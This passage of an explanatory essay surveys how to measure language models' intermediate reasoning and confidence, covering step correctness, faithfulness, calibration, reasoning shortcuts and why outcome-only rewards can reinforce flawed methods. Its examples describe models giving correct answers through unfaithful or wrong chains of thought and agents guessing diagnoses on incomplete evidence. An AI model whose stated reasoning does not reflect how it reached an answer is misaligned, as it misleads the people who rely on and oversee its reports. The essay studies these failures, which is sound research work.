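# Measuring a language model's intermediate causal reasoning and confidence scores directly

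## What final-answer accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selecting a token and adding it to the text so far. Developers usually test these models on questions with known answers and report end-task accuracy, which is the share of questions whose final answer is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. This measure is easy to compute with a script, and two laboratories that run the same test get comparable numbers. People who only want answers, and whose questions resemble those in the test, need to know little else.

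Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm, which is the only part that counts toward the accuracy score.

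Many applications also split the work between several calls to a model, organized into modules that each have their own job and output. *C-Evolve* (2025) defines such a system as a set of modules, each with its own input and output format, plus control logic that passes outputs between them. According to *QUIVER* (2026), chaining calls this way is now the dominant design for AI applications in production, and when an application returns a poor response, its operators cannot tell which module is responsible.

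Suppose a company that stores vaccines uses a system with three modules to read its incident reports. The first module names the cause of an incident, the second labels the confidence in that cause, and the third says whether the incident was equipment failure or human error. One report describes a cold store that warmed overnight and spoiled a batch. The compressor stopped at 2 a.m., and the thermostat showed a rising temperature until staff arrived at six. If the system names a broken thermostat, labels its confidence "high" and answers "equipment failure", the answer is correct and earns full marks, although the cause is wrong and the confidence label is misleading.

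Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found that systems built from modules can answer questions about images correctly even when a module's output is wrong. One system correctly judged the sentence "All the dogs are black" to be false, but its module for finding dogs had missed one, because training had merged that module's job with that of the module for picking out the black ones.

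### Four questions behind one score

The cold-store case raises four separate questions.

- Is the answer right? This is what end-task accuracy counts.
- Is each step right? Step correctness is judged on the step alone, so "broken thermostat" fails whatever answer follows.
- Does the answer depend on the steps? To test step dependence, someone could overwrite the cause with "a worker left the door open" and run the answer module again. If the output is still "equipment failure", the named cause had no influence on it.
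- Does the confidence match the chance of being right? If the system puts 70% on each of 100 causes, about 70 of them should be correct. This match is calibration.

In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to their accuracy figures that checking the final answer cannot show whether a model reached it "through valid logical steps, by chance, or via an erroneous reasoning path".

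The triangle example shows the difference between a step being correct and the answer depending on it, which are easy to confuse. In one failure that Barez and colleagues describe, a model writes 16 for the third side, then later uses "the hypotenuse length of 13" and reaches the right perimeter. Following the written steps literally would give 33, so the answer did not come from the incorrect step. They also imagine a prompt with a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may carry out every earlier step correctly and then copy the 32, in which case the hint determines the answer.

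Reading the written steps also can't reveal every case in which a model ignores them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, study small models that do arithmetic on remainders after division by 97. A correct chain runs from 2 × 9 − 19 to 18 − 19 to 96, since −1 leaves the remainder 96. If the 18 is replaced with 20, a model that uses the written step will output 1, while a model that ignores it and computes from the original expression will still output 96. Without this change, both models write the same correct chain, so neither final-answer accuracy nor step correctness can distinguish them.

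### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems correctly answer the same 80 of 100 questions. An expert then reads the reasoning behind each correct answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid reasoning | 78 | 48 |
| Correct answer, faulty reasoning | 2 | 32 |
| Wrong answer | 20 | 20 |
| End-task accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is the sum of the first two rows, so with an accuracy of 80%, the number of correct answers with valid reasoning could be anything from 0 to 80. A longer test would measure accuracy more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the range of possible splits between valid and invalid reasoning. The two systems have identical marks on every question, so no statistic based only on those marks can tell them apart, and someone has to examine the reasoning steps.

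For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) injected software faults into two test applications and had language-model agents investigate. They recorded whether each agent named the right component and fault type, and whether it collected all the evidence that annotators considered necessary. On one application, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had similar accuracy, at 68% and 67%, but GPT-5 collected complete evidence in 39% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 62%. GPT-5 was right on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases, about half of its correct diagnoses.

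To test whether the annotations missed valid routes to the answer, the same researchers checked by hand a sample of 100 runs, from three models, that had ended in a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence. The investigation really was incomplete in 95% of them; in the other 5%, the agent had found a valid route that the annotations lacked. Their results also show that total scores can understate how often answer and evidence disagree. Qwen3.5-27B scored 72% on accuracy and 64% on complete evidence, a gap of 8 points, but it was right without complete evidence in 15.7% of cases and wrong despite complete evidence in 8.0%. The two errors partly cancel in the totals, so answer and evidence need to be scored together, case by case.

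In a case from *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a company dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million, because a table of exchange rates is serving the previous day's rates. Two agents both name the exchange-rate table as the cause, but one inspected the rates and payments and traced the figures through to the dashboard, while the other read the dashboard figure and a build log and guessed. Across seven proprietary models, accuracy averaged 48%, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported, meaning that the agent had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence. This measures which evidence the agent opened and, as Kwok and colleagues note, does not establish that the diagnosis depended on its contents.

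### When the difference matters

If nobody ever changed the questions or read the reasoning, System B would be as good as System A. Both things happen.

An error that doesn't affect the answer to one question can make the answer to a slightly different question wrong. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model computed 26,047 where the correct value was 25,913. The next operation took the smaller of 88 × 26,047 − 96 and −69. The result is −69 with either value, so the model's answer was correct. The example scores 1 for the answer and 0.6 for the process. If the operation had taken the larger number, the same error would have produced a wrong answer. In the cold store example, the equivalent change is to ask which part the technician should replace. Changes of this kind could make 32 of System B's correct answers wrong, compared with two of System A's.

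Accuracy can fall a long way when the wording changes. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, while the form of the responses stayed intact. A score on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence about the next version, and readers can't rely on how a response looks to spot errors. The drop does not prove that the original correct answers rested on bad reasoning, since a distraction can disrupt good reasoning too.

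The other situation is when a reader acts on the stated cause. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers who repair a failed service need the diagnosis's evidence and reasoning as well as the name of the faulty part, because they work from it. The technician at the cold store who believes the report will replace a working thermostat, and the compressor will stop again. In the *Cloud-OpsBench* audit, 73% of the sampled runs guessed correctly but ended at a log message that showed the symptom, without tracing it to a source. Whoever did the repair would still have had to find the defect.

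Researchers also rely on stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% made central claims that hold only if the chain reflects what the model computed. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made such claims.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number or label for how likely an output is to be correct. Researchers obtain one in four main ways:

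- They combine the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.
- They ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words.
- They sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree.
- They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whether the answer is right.

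Access to the model limits which methods can be used. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 11 need only the model's output. The other 16 need its internal numbers, so they work only on open models.

Different ways of measuring confidence can give quite different results for the same answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions separate right from wrong answers moderately well. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree on which method is best, variously favouring stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among samples. It finds that the ranking can change with how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

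A confidence score also has to specify what it applies to. If Systems A and B both put 80% on every answer, both are calibrated overall, since each gets 80 of 100 answers correct. But a reader may take the 80% to apply to the named cause. If the cause is right only when the reasoning is valid and the answer is correct, 80% is close to the actual rate for System A, 78%, but far above the rate for System B, 48%.

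### "Causal" and "faithful"

In this literature, "causal" can describe the subject of the reasoning or its effect on the answer. Causal reasoning is about what causes what, such as whether the compressor or the thermostat spoiled the vaccine. Whether the sentence about the compressor influenced the final answer is a question of step dependence, which arises just as much in algebra. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a case that involves both. The written reasoning concludes that a causal claim is invalid because of confounding, meaning that a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the effect, but the final label is "valid". The causal reasoning may be good, but the label does not follow from it.

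Authors use "faithfulness" for at least three properties. Subramanian and colleagues call a system faithful when its modules produce the correct outputs, which is step correctness. *FACT-E* (2026) uses the word in much the same sense, for correct content and sound links between steps. In the arithmetic experiments, Wang and colleagues define it once as a match with the correct chain and once as step dependence, meaning whether the answer changes when the step changes. Other authors apply the word to confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a "confidence-faithfulness gap", in which a model's stated confidence and its internal signal of whether it is right are separate quantities. Barez and colleagues require several properties, including that the chain include every factor critical to the answer.

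These are distinct properties. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave diverging results on the same data. A claim that a model's reasoning is "70% faithful" therefore means little unless its author names the property measured and the test used.

### Rewarding the answer alone

Developers also use final answers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule or another program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent case. The company DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question and checked each final answer by a fixed rule. It added a reward for format but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The algorithm then rated each output by subtracting the group's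 mean reward from the output's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct output gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An output that reached the right answer through two errors that cancelled gets the same +1.7 as a sound derivation, and training makes its whole text more likely, including the errors. Training raised accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, notes that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning" and reports that models trained this way still frequently write invalid proofs.

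## Why correct answers do not determine the steps behind them

Training on final answers alone can distinguish two ways of reasoning only if they give different answers to some training question. Suppose the cold-store system picks one of four causes, then answers "equipment failure" for a broken compressor or thermostat and "human error" for an open door or a wrong setting. If the cause module swaps the compressor and the thermostat in every report, the final answer is still right every time. More reports with the same two possible answers would not expose the swap.

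Two lines of theory make this precise. One counts the wrong intermediate outputs that fit a given set of answers, and the other shows which steps become more frequent when training rewards correct answers.

### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with logical rules. The network extracts concepts from an input such as an image, and the rules derive a label from them. The training data normally contain labels but not concepts, so the network learns its concepts only through their effect on the labels.

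They define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that differs from the true concepts but still reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set, where likelihood is the probability the model gives to the correct labels. Longer training or more examples can remove an ordinary mistake because it lowers the likelihood. Since a shortcut already has the highest possible likelihood, nothing in the training signal pushes the model away from it.

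The main example is a self-driving car. Its network detects red lights, green lights and pedestrians in camera images, and the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still produces the right decision every time, even if the training set contains every possible scene. But suppose someone reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that emergencies override red lights. If a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light and the ambulance doesn't stop.

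To count the shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues assume that each image reveals its true concepts, so that two different combinations of concepts never produce the same image. They also assume that each combination has exactly one correct label, that the model's list of concepts matches the true list, and that data are unlimited. A network that always gives a definite reading then amounts to a mapping α, from each true combination g to the combination α(g) that the network reports. Write β(g) for the label that the rules assign to g. Every label is correct exactly when

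β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

They prove that the number of perfect deterministic solutions equals the number of mappings α that meet this condition. The intended mapping, α(g) = g, always meets it, and all the others that do are shortcuts. If the network can learn any mapping and every combination occurs, each of the n combinations that share a label can map to any of those n. This gives nⁿ possibilities for that label, and the total is the product over all labels. The four causes in the cold store, two per label, give 2² × 2² = 16 mappings. Systems that reason with probabilities can also mix two perfect solutions in any proportion, so one shortcut is enough to create infinitely many.

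The condition depends on the rules and the data, not on the quality of the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the only rule is that two digits between 0 and 3 must sum to 3, a network can swap 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 and still satisfy the rule.

### A worked example: the exclusive-or of two bits

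The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so the pairs 00 and 11 share the label 0, and 01 and 10 share the label 1. For each of the four input pairs, a network that can learn any mapping can report either of the two pairs with the correct label. This gives 2⁴ = 16 perfect solutions, of which one is intended. In one of the other 15, the network reports 00 whenever the bits agree and 01 whenever they differ. It gets every label right but always reports the first bit as 0.

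If the network has to read each bit separately, the only remaining solutions are to read both bits correctly or to flip both. Flipping both doesn't change whether the bits differ, so the labels are still correct. Flipping or ignoring just one produces wrong labels.

If an annotator records the true bits for one of the four pairs, the unrestricted network still has two possible readings for each of the other three, so 8 solutions remain. In the network that reads each bit separately, the annotation rules out the flipped reading and leaves only the intended solution. The table also lists two other remedies: requiring the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, and training it on a second label for whether both bits are 1.

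| What training uses | Any mapping allowed | Each bit read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or labels only | 16 | 2 |
| Labels plus the true bits for one pair | 8 | 1 |
| Labels plus reconstruction of the input | 4 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or labels plus "both bits are 1" labels | 4 | 1 |

The counts grow quickly with problem size. For the exclusive-or of three bits, four combinations share each label, so the unrestricted count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

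### Remedies and their limits

The most effective remedy in the small example is an architecture that reads each bit separately. Marconato and colleagues tested this approach on DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, three systems that use the rules in different ways. Without this change, they trained each system on every combination of three bits until 30 runs had near-perfect likelihood, and every run learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the runs learned one. No run learned a shortcut once the systems had to read each bit or digit separately.

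Reading each object separately only works if the input can be divided into objects. Two handwritten digits can be separated, but a street scene needs boxes or outlines around each object. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, reports that hand-drawn boxes are rarely available and automatic ones add their own errors.

It also fails when the training data leave out combinations. In another test, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, always two even digits or two odd ones. The even sums were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all four sums right. The table shows how well the systems, all of which read each digit separately, identified the digits. The measure is F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed digits and false reports.

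| Added to the labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Annotation of the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotation and an entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any mitigation, the three systems scored 85, 99 and 98 on the sums while getting almost every digit wrong. Fixing the readings of 4 and 9 through annotation leaves the intended mapping as the only perfect solution, but annotation alone hardly helped two of the systems. The theorem counts only perfect solutions, and training may still settle on an imperfect one. Adding the entropy penalty, which pushes a network to use all the digits about equally often, made a large difference.

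Annotating every concept in every example would remove all shortcuts, but few projects can afford it. Some recent papers try to use very few annotations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which are typical examples that link each concept to its appearance. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between interpretations that fit the correct answers equally well. The overview recommends prototypes where examples of the same concept form clear clusters in the network's internal representation.

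Another way to break ties is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts, because a mapping then has to satisfy the rules of every task. One test used only three digit pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gives the right sum for each pair, but it makes the product of 0 and 2 come out as 1. Training on sums alone gave digit scores of about 0, while training on both sums and products gave scores above 98. In the cold store, the extra task could be naming the part the technician should replace, which would distinguish the compressor from the thermostat. However, someone has to find and label such a task, and the overview lists how to design these tasks efficiently as an open problem.

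Reconstruction needs no annotations. A second network is trained to rebuild the input from the concepts, which it can't do if the first network assigns the same concepts to two different inputs. This rules out mappings that merge concepts but not mappings that swap them, so both solutions remain possible when the network reads each bit separately. Rebuilding a photograph of a street is also much harder than rebuilding an image of a digit.

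If a network learns concepts without constraints on which ones, researchers can sometimes rename them afterwards. For example, if the network consistently swaps 4 and 8, swapping the labels corrects the error. But renaming cannot separate 4 from 6 if the network outputs 5 for both.

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained on the actions alone, it scored 71 on actions and 39 on concepts. Adding concept annotations to the training raised the concept score to about 61 and lowered the action score to 68. Part of the shortfall came from errors in the annotations, which often marked the concepts for turning left as absent when they were present. Such systems also tend to be very confident about the concepts they get wrong, so their confidence scores are of little use for detecting these errors.

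### Which steps an outcome reward makes more frequent

The count of shortcuts describes where training could end up. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses which way an outcome reward moves a model that writes a chain of thought. The paper's simplified language model has a fixed set of skills, each of which produces one next token from the text so far. The model picks a skill at every step, and training changes how often it picks each skill but not what the skill does. One sequence of skills, the correct chain, always yields a right answer, though other sequences may sometimes yield one too.

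For each step they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | step chosen) / P(success | step not chosen),

where success means a correct final answer. They then prove that one round of training changes the model's score for the step, on average, by a positive constant times

P(step | success) × (1 − P(step)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors are never negative, so the third determines whether the step becomes more likely (ρ above 1) or less likely (ρ below 1). The product simplifies to P(step | success) − P(step), the step's share of successful attempts minus its share of all attempts. The formula has no term for whether the step is correct.

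Suppose a model can begin a problem by setting up the right equation or by applying a rule of thumb that is wrong in general. The equation leads to hard algebra that the model often gets wrong, so attempts that start with the equation succeed 30% of the time. The rule of thumb happens to give the right answer 40% of the time. The ratio for the equation is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and 1 − 1/0.75 = −1/3, which is negative, so training makes the right step less likely.

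If the model makes 1,000 attempts, half with each method, and succeeds 150 times with the equation and 200 times with the rule of thumb, the equation accounts for 50% of the attempts but only 43% of the successes. If each method's success rate stays the same and the model uses the equation in each new round in proportion to its share of the previous round's successes, that share falls to 36% and then 30%. End-task accuracy meanwhile rises from 35% toward 40%, so developers who watched only accuracy would conclude that training was going well.

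Barzilai and colleagues also prove that outcome rewards lead the model to the correct chain if, at every step of the chain, the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and if both remain true as the model improves. (This margin α is unrelated to the mapping above.) The number of training rounds needed grows with 1 + 1/α and roughly with the square of the chain's length, so long chains are manageable if the margin is not too small.

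The size of the margin α depends on what happens after a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the model still has a chance λ of reaching the right answer after each wrong step, which makes α at least (1 − λ)/λ. The factor 1 + 1/α is then at most 2 when λ is 0.5 and at most 10 when λ is 0.9. A model that usually recovers from its errors therefore gets a weaker signal about which of its steps were wrong.

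Parity, the exclusive-or extended to many bits, is the opposite extreme. The model reads a string of d bits and must learn which of them count toward the answer. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, and a correct choice at one position raises that chance only if all the other choices are correct too. If the model starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1/2^(d−1), which for 20 bits is about two in a million. Training may still succeed, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with d. Barzilai and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, because a wrong step in ordinary reasoning usually does lower the chance of a right answer.

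The result of training also depends on the starting model. The researchers construct a task with two steps and two options at each. Choosing the right option twice always succeeds, choosing the wrong option twice succeeds half the time, and mixing them always fails. If the model initially picks the right option with probability p at each step, a right first step succeeds with probability p and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)/2, so the right step has the advantage only if p is above 1/3. Above 1/3, training with very large batches converges to 100% success. Below it, the model converges to the wrong option and stays at 50%, even though it could carry out the right plan from the start.

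*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more encouraging theorem about whole chains, for the same group-based algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1. The theorem assumes that correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect chains do. Correct chains then score above the group's mean on average and incorrect ones below it, so the share of correct chains rises. This assumption is easier to accept than the corresponding one for a single step, because an accurate, complete chain has already reached the answer, whereas mistakes can still follow a correct first step.

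But the theorem compares averages. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are correct, 20% use a flawed method that happens to give the right answer to every training question, and 60% fail. Correct chains always give the right answer and incorrect ones do so a quarter of the time, so the assumption holds. The correct and flawed methods get the same reward, so training makes both more likely to the same degree. Once the failing chains have disappeared, half of the remaining chains still use the flawed method. Every output in a group now gets the same reward, which leaves no signal to learn from. The flawed method corresponds to the reasoning shortcut in the driving example.

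### When outcomes carry as much information as steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict much of this. They compared data that records a reward for each step of an attempt with data that records only the total reward. When only totals are available, their method finds step rewards whose sums best match those totals, adds them to the data, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

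They bound the error in the predicted total reward of any policy, meaning any way of choosing steps. Up to a constant, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward models and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the policy takes some step in some situation more often than the recorded attempts did. All else equal, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts. The number of attempts required therefore grows polynomially with the number of steps, where many researchers had expected exponential growth.

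The amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the number of steps if the data had to cover whole sequences. Suppose the recorded attempts include 20 steps with two options each, and each option was taken half the time. A particular sequence of choices is then about a million times rarer in the data than under a policy that always follows it. But if all attempts pass through the same situations, each single choice is only two times rarer. Jia and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed depends on the smaller factor.

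Their theorem is compatible with shortcuts because its guarantee is only about total reward. A reward model that scored the first step of every attempt 0.2 too low and the second 0.2 too high would still predict every total perfectly. Jia and colleagues point out that such errors can cancel, which is acceptable for their purpose because they want a policy that earns a high total. But the cause module that swaps the compressor with the thermostat also earns the highest possible total, despite the swap.

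It is also compatible with the failures that Barzilai and colleagues found. In their two-step task, suppose the model starts with p = 0.3 and we record 1,000 attempts. About 90 choose the right option twice, and all of those succeed. About 490 choose the wrong option twice, and 245 of those succeed. The rest choose one of each and fail. Comparing whole plans in these records shows which is better. But training that adjusts one step at a time still shifts the model toward the wrong option, because a right first step succeeds 30% of the time and a wrong one 35%. Barzilai and colleagues note that training can fail without any statistical barrier, and Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms.

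The favourable result is also weaker for language models, because it relies on many attempts passing through the same situation. When a model writes text, the situation at each step is all the text so far, which two attempts rarely share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps here essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences, which brings back the exponential factor.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to models that gather their own data during training. Outcome rewards are again enough, with a polynomial number of attempts, if one fixed distribution of situations and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. But the paper also gives a problem where, even with only two steps, learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of parameters in the reward,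 while learning from step rewards takes roughly d².

Developers sometimes derive step scores from outcomes by having the model continue from a given step many times and recording how often the answer is right. One such score is the advantage, which is the expected reward after taking the step minus the expected reward before choosing it. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage preserves the best policy. Using only the expected reward after the step can lead to a worse policy. Neither score measures whether the step is correct. In the example with the equation and the rule of thumb, the right step succeeds 30% of the time and the average success rate is 35%, so the right step has an advantage of −5 percentage points.

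### From idealised models to language models

The counts of shortcuts do not carry over directly to language models, because they are based on fixed rules and a fixed list of concepts. A language model learns how to get from its intermediate text to an answer. The ambiguity is worse without fixed rules, because a system can learn wrong concepts, wrong rules or both and still give correct labels. The 2025 overview calls such cases "joint reasoning shortcuts", and they can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts. Annotating the concepts helps less here, since a system can have accurate concepts and still combine them by the wrong rules.

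Language models and vision-language models, which also take images, are trained on a wide range of material. A model that has to match millions of captions to images probably needs to distinguish red lights from pedestrians. According to the overview, this broad training should work somewhat like extra tasks and concept annotation. But the overview also cites evidence that vision-language models fail to identify some basic visual concepts. And when researchers prompted language models to write down concepts and a program for solving a task, the models sometimes produced symbols that did not match the input but still gave accurate answers. The overview calls this an analogue of reasoning shortcuts and leaves open whether these models have shortcuts in the strict sense.

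Papers on language models also use "shortcut" in other senses. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" to mean exploiting a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the checker while writing a plausible derivation, and tests for it by checking whether the answer fails once the hint or loophole is removed. Earlier work on question answering used "reasoning shortcut" for keyword matching. For example, a model asked in which city of the Orange Free State the writer of *The Lord of the Rings* was born can answer Bloemfontein because the question mentions the Orange Free State, without identifying Tolkien. Both senses describe how a model uses its input, whereas a reasoning shortcut in Marconato's sense is a property of the learned concepts, so removing a hint would not reveal it.

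Barzilai and colleagues assume that training only changes how often a model uses skills it already has. Their simplified model also has chains of a fixed length, skills that never propose the same token, and training on successful attempts only. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first assumption for arithmetic, where outcome rewards changed the distribution of final outputs but did not reshape the model's internal representations of reasoning errors. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Wen and colleagues dispute the broader claim that RLVR merely reweights reasoning the original model could already produce. It is still unclear how to measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model, so nobody knows how often a correct step has a ratio below 1.

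Some indirect evidence suggests that the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning matters most where the starting model is weak. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) graded the reasoning behind correct answers and found it worse on questions that the model had rarely solved before training. On the hardest questions, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training. The theory would predict this if correct steps on those questions seldom led to correct answers, but the grades alone cannot establish that cause. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also found that accuracy can improve without the answer becoming more dependent on the written reasoning.

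## Scoring causal reasoning stage by stage against reference answers

The most direct way to find a wrong step behind a right answer is to compare each step's output with a record of what it should have been. For the cold store, an engineer would read each incident report, write down the true cause, and score the cause module separately from the answer module. If the cause module swapped the compressor and the thermostat, as in the earlier example, its score on those reports would be zero. However, someone has to decide what each step should output, and experts can disagree about that for causal questions.

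### Networks built from modules

Subramanian and colleagues introduced systematic scoring of this kind in 2020 for neural module networks. Such a network turns a sentence into a small program and runs it with trained modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs and counts them, picks out the black ones and counts those, then checks that the two counts are equal. Before this work, researchers had mostly checked module outputs by looking at a few examples.

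Experts marked the correct output of each module for 536 examples from NLVR2, a test in which a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. The team also labelled 215 questions from DROP, a reading test that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic. During scoring they gave every network the correct program, so that a mistake in translating the sentence into a program would not lower the modules' scores.

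On images, a module assigns each candidate box a probability of belonging to its output, and an annotator draws the correct boxes. The module chooses every box with a probability above 0.5. A chosen box is right if the area it shares with an annotated box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of chosen boxes that are right, recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a picture shows four dogs and the module chooses three boxes, two of them on dogs, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. The candidate boxes don't always fit the annotated ones, so the best possible average F1 was 0.89.

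On text, a module spreads probability over the words of a passage. Its score is

I = −Σ log(probability placed on correct span i),

summed over the correct spans, and lower is better. With one correct span, a module that puts 0.8 on it scores 0.22 and one that puts 0.1 on it scores 2.30. With two correct spans, even a perfect module scores 1.39, because it has to divide its probability between them. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions but mean little by themselves.

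The table shows the results on images.

| Network | End-task accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module shown only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained modules instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Both changes together | 68.7% | 0.47 |

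The most accurate of these networks had by far the worst modules. Its counting module received the image features as well as the boxes passed to it, so it could learn to find the objects itself, and training put little pressure on the finding module to find them correctly. In one example, the finding module's probabilities were meaningless, but the count was still correct. The other two counting modules receive only the boxes and their probabilities, so those networks rely more on the earlier modules to find the objects.

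The remaining changes address other ways for modules to merge. Language encoders mix a word's context into its representation, so the representation of "llamas" in a sentence about llamas eating also includes "eating". One module meant to find llamas selected none of them, presumably because none was eating. Hiding the other words fixed this. The team also pretrained two of the modules directly on their own tasks, using another dataset with labelled objects. Together with the change of counting module, these steps lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised average F1 from 0.11 to 0.47, still well short of 0.89. Scores varied widely between objects, with 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

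On text, extra training for the modules that find numbers and dates improved both scores. The module score fell from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the answer score rose from 65.3 to 65.7. But in networks that had to learn their own programs, adding a module that predicts the answer directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 and worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether better modules help when the questions change, as they should if wrong modules are shortcuts. For images, the team tested networks on longer programs than in training, on more filtering steps, and on a combination of modules that never occurred together in training. Networks with better modules did no better, and the one with the worst modules tended to do best. For text, the team trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". The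 extra module training raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 F1. The results may differ because the new text questions reuse the same number-finding step, so an error there carries over directly, while even the best image network still had poor modules. A good score for step correctness doesn't guarantee a good score on new questions, or vice versa.

### Separating the research design from the number

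*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores causal analyses of real data in two parts, identification and estimation. Identification means choosing a research design that could recover the effect from the available data under stated assumptions. Estimation means calculating the effect once the design is fixed.

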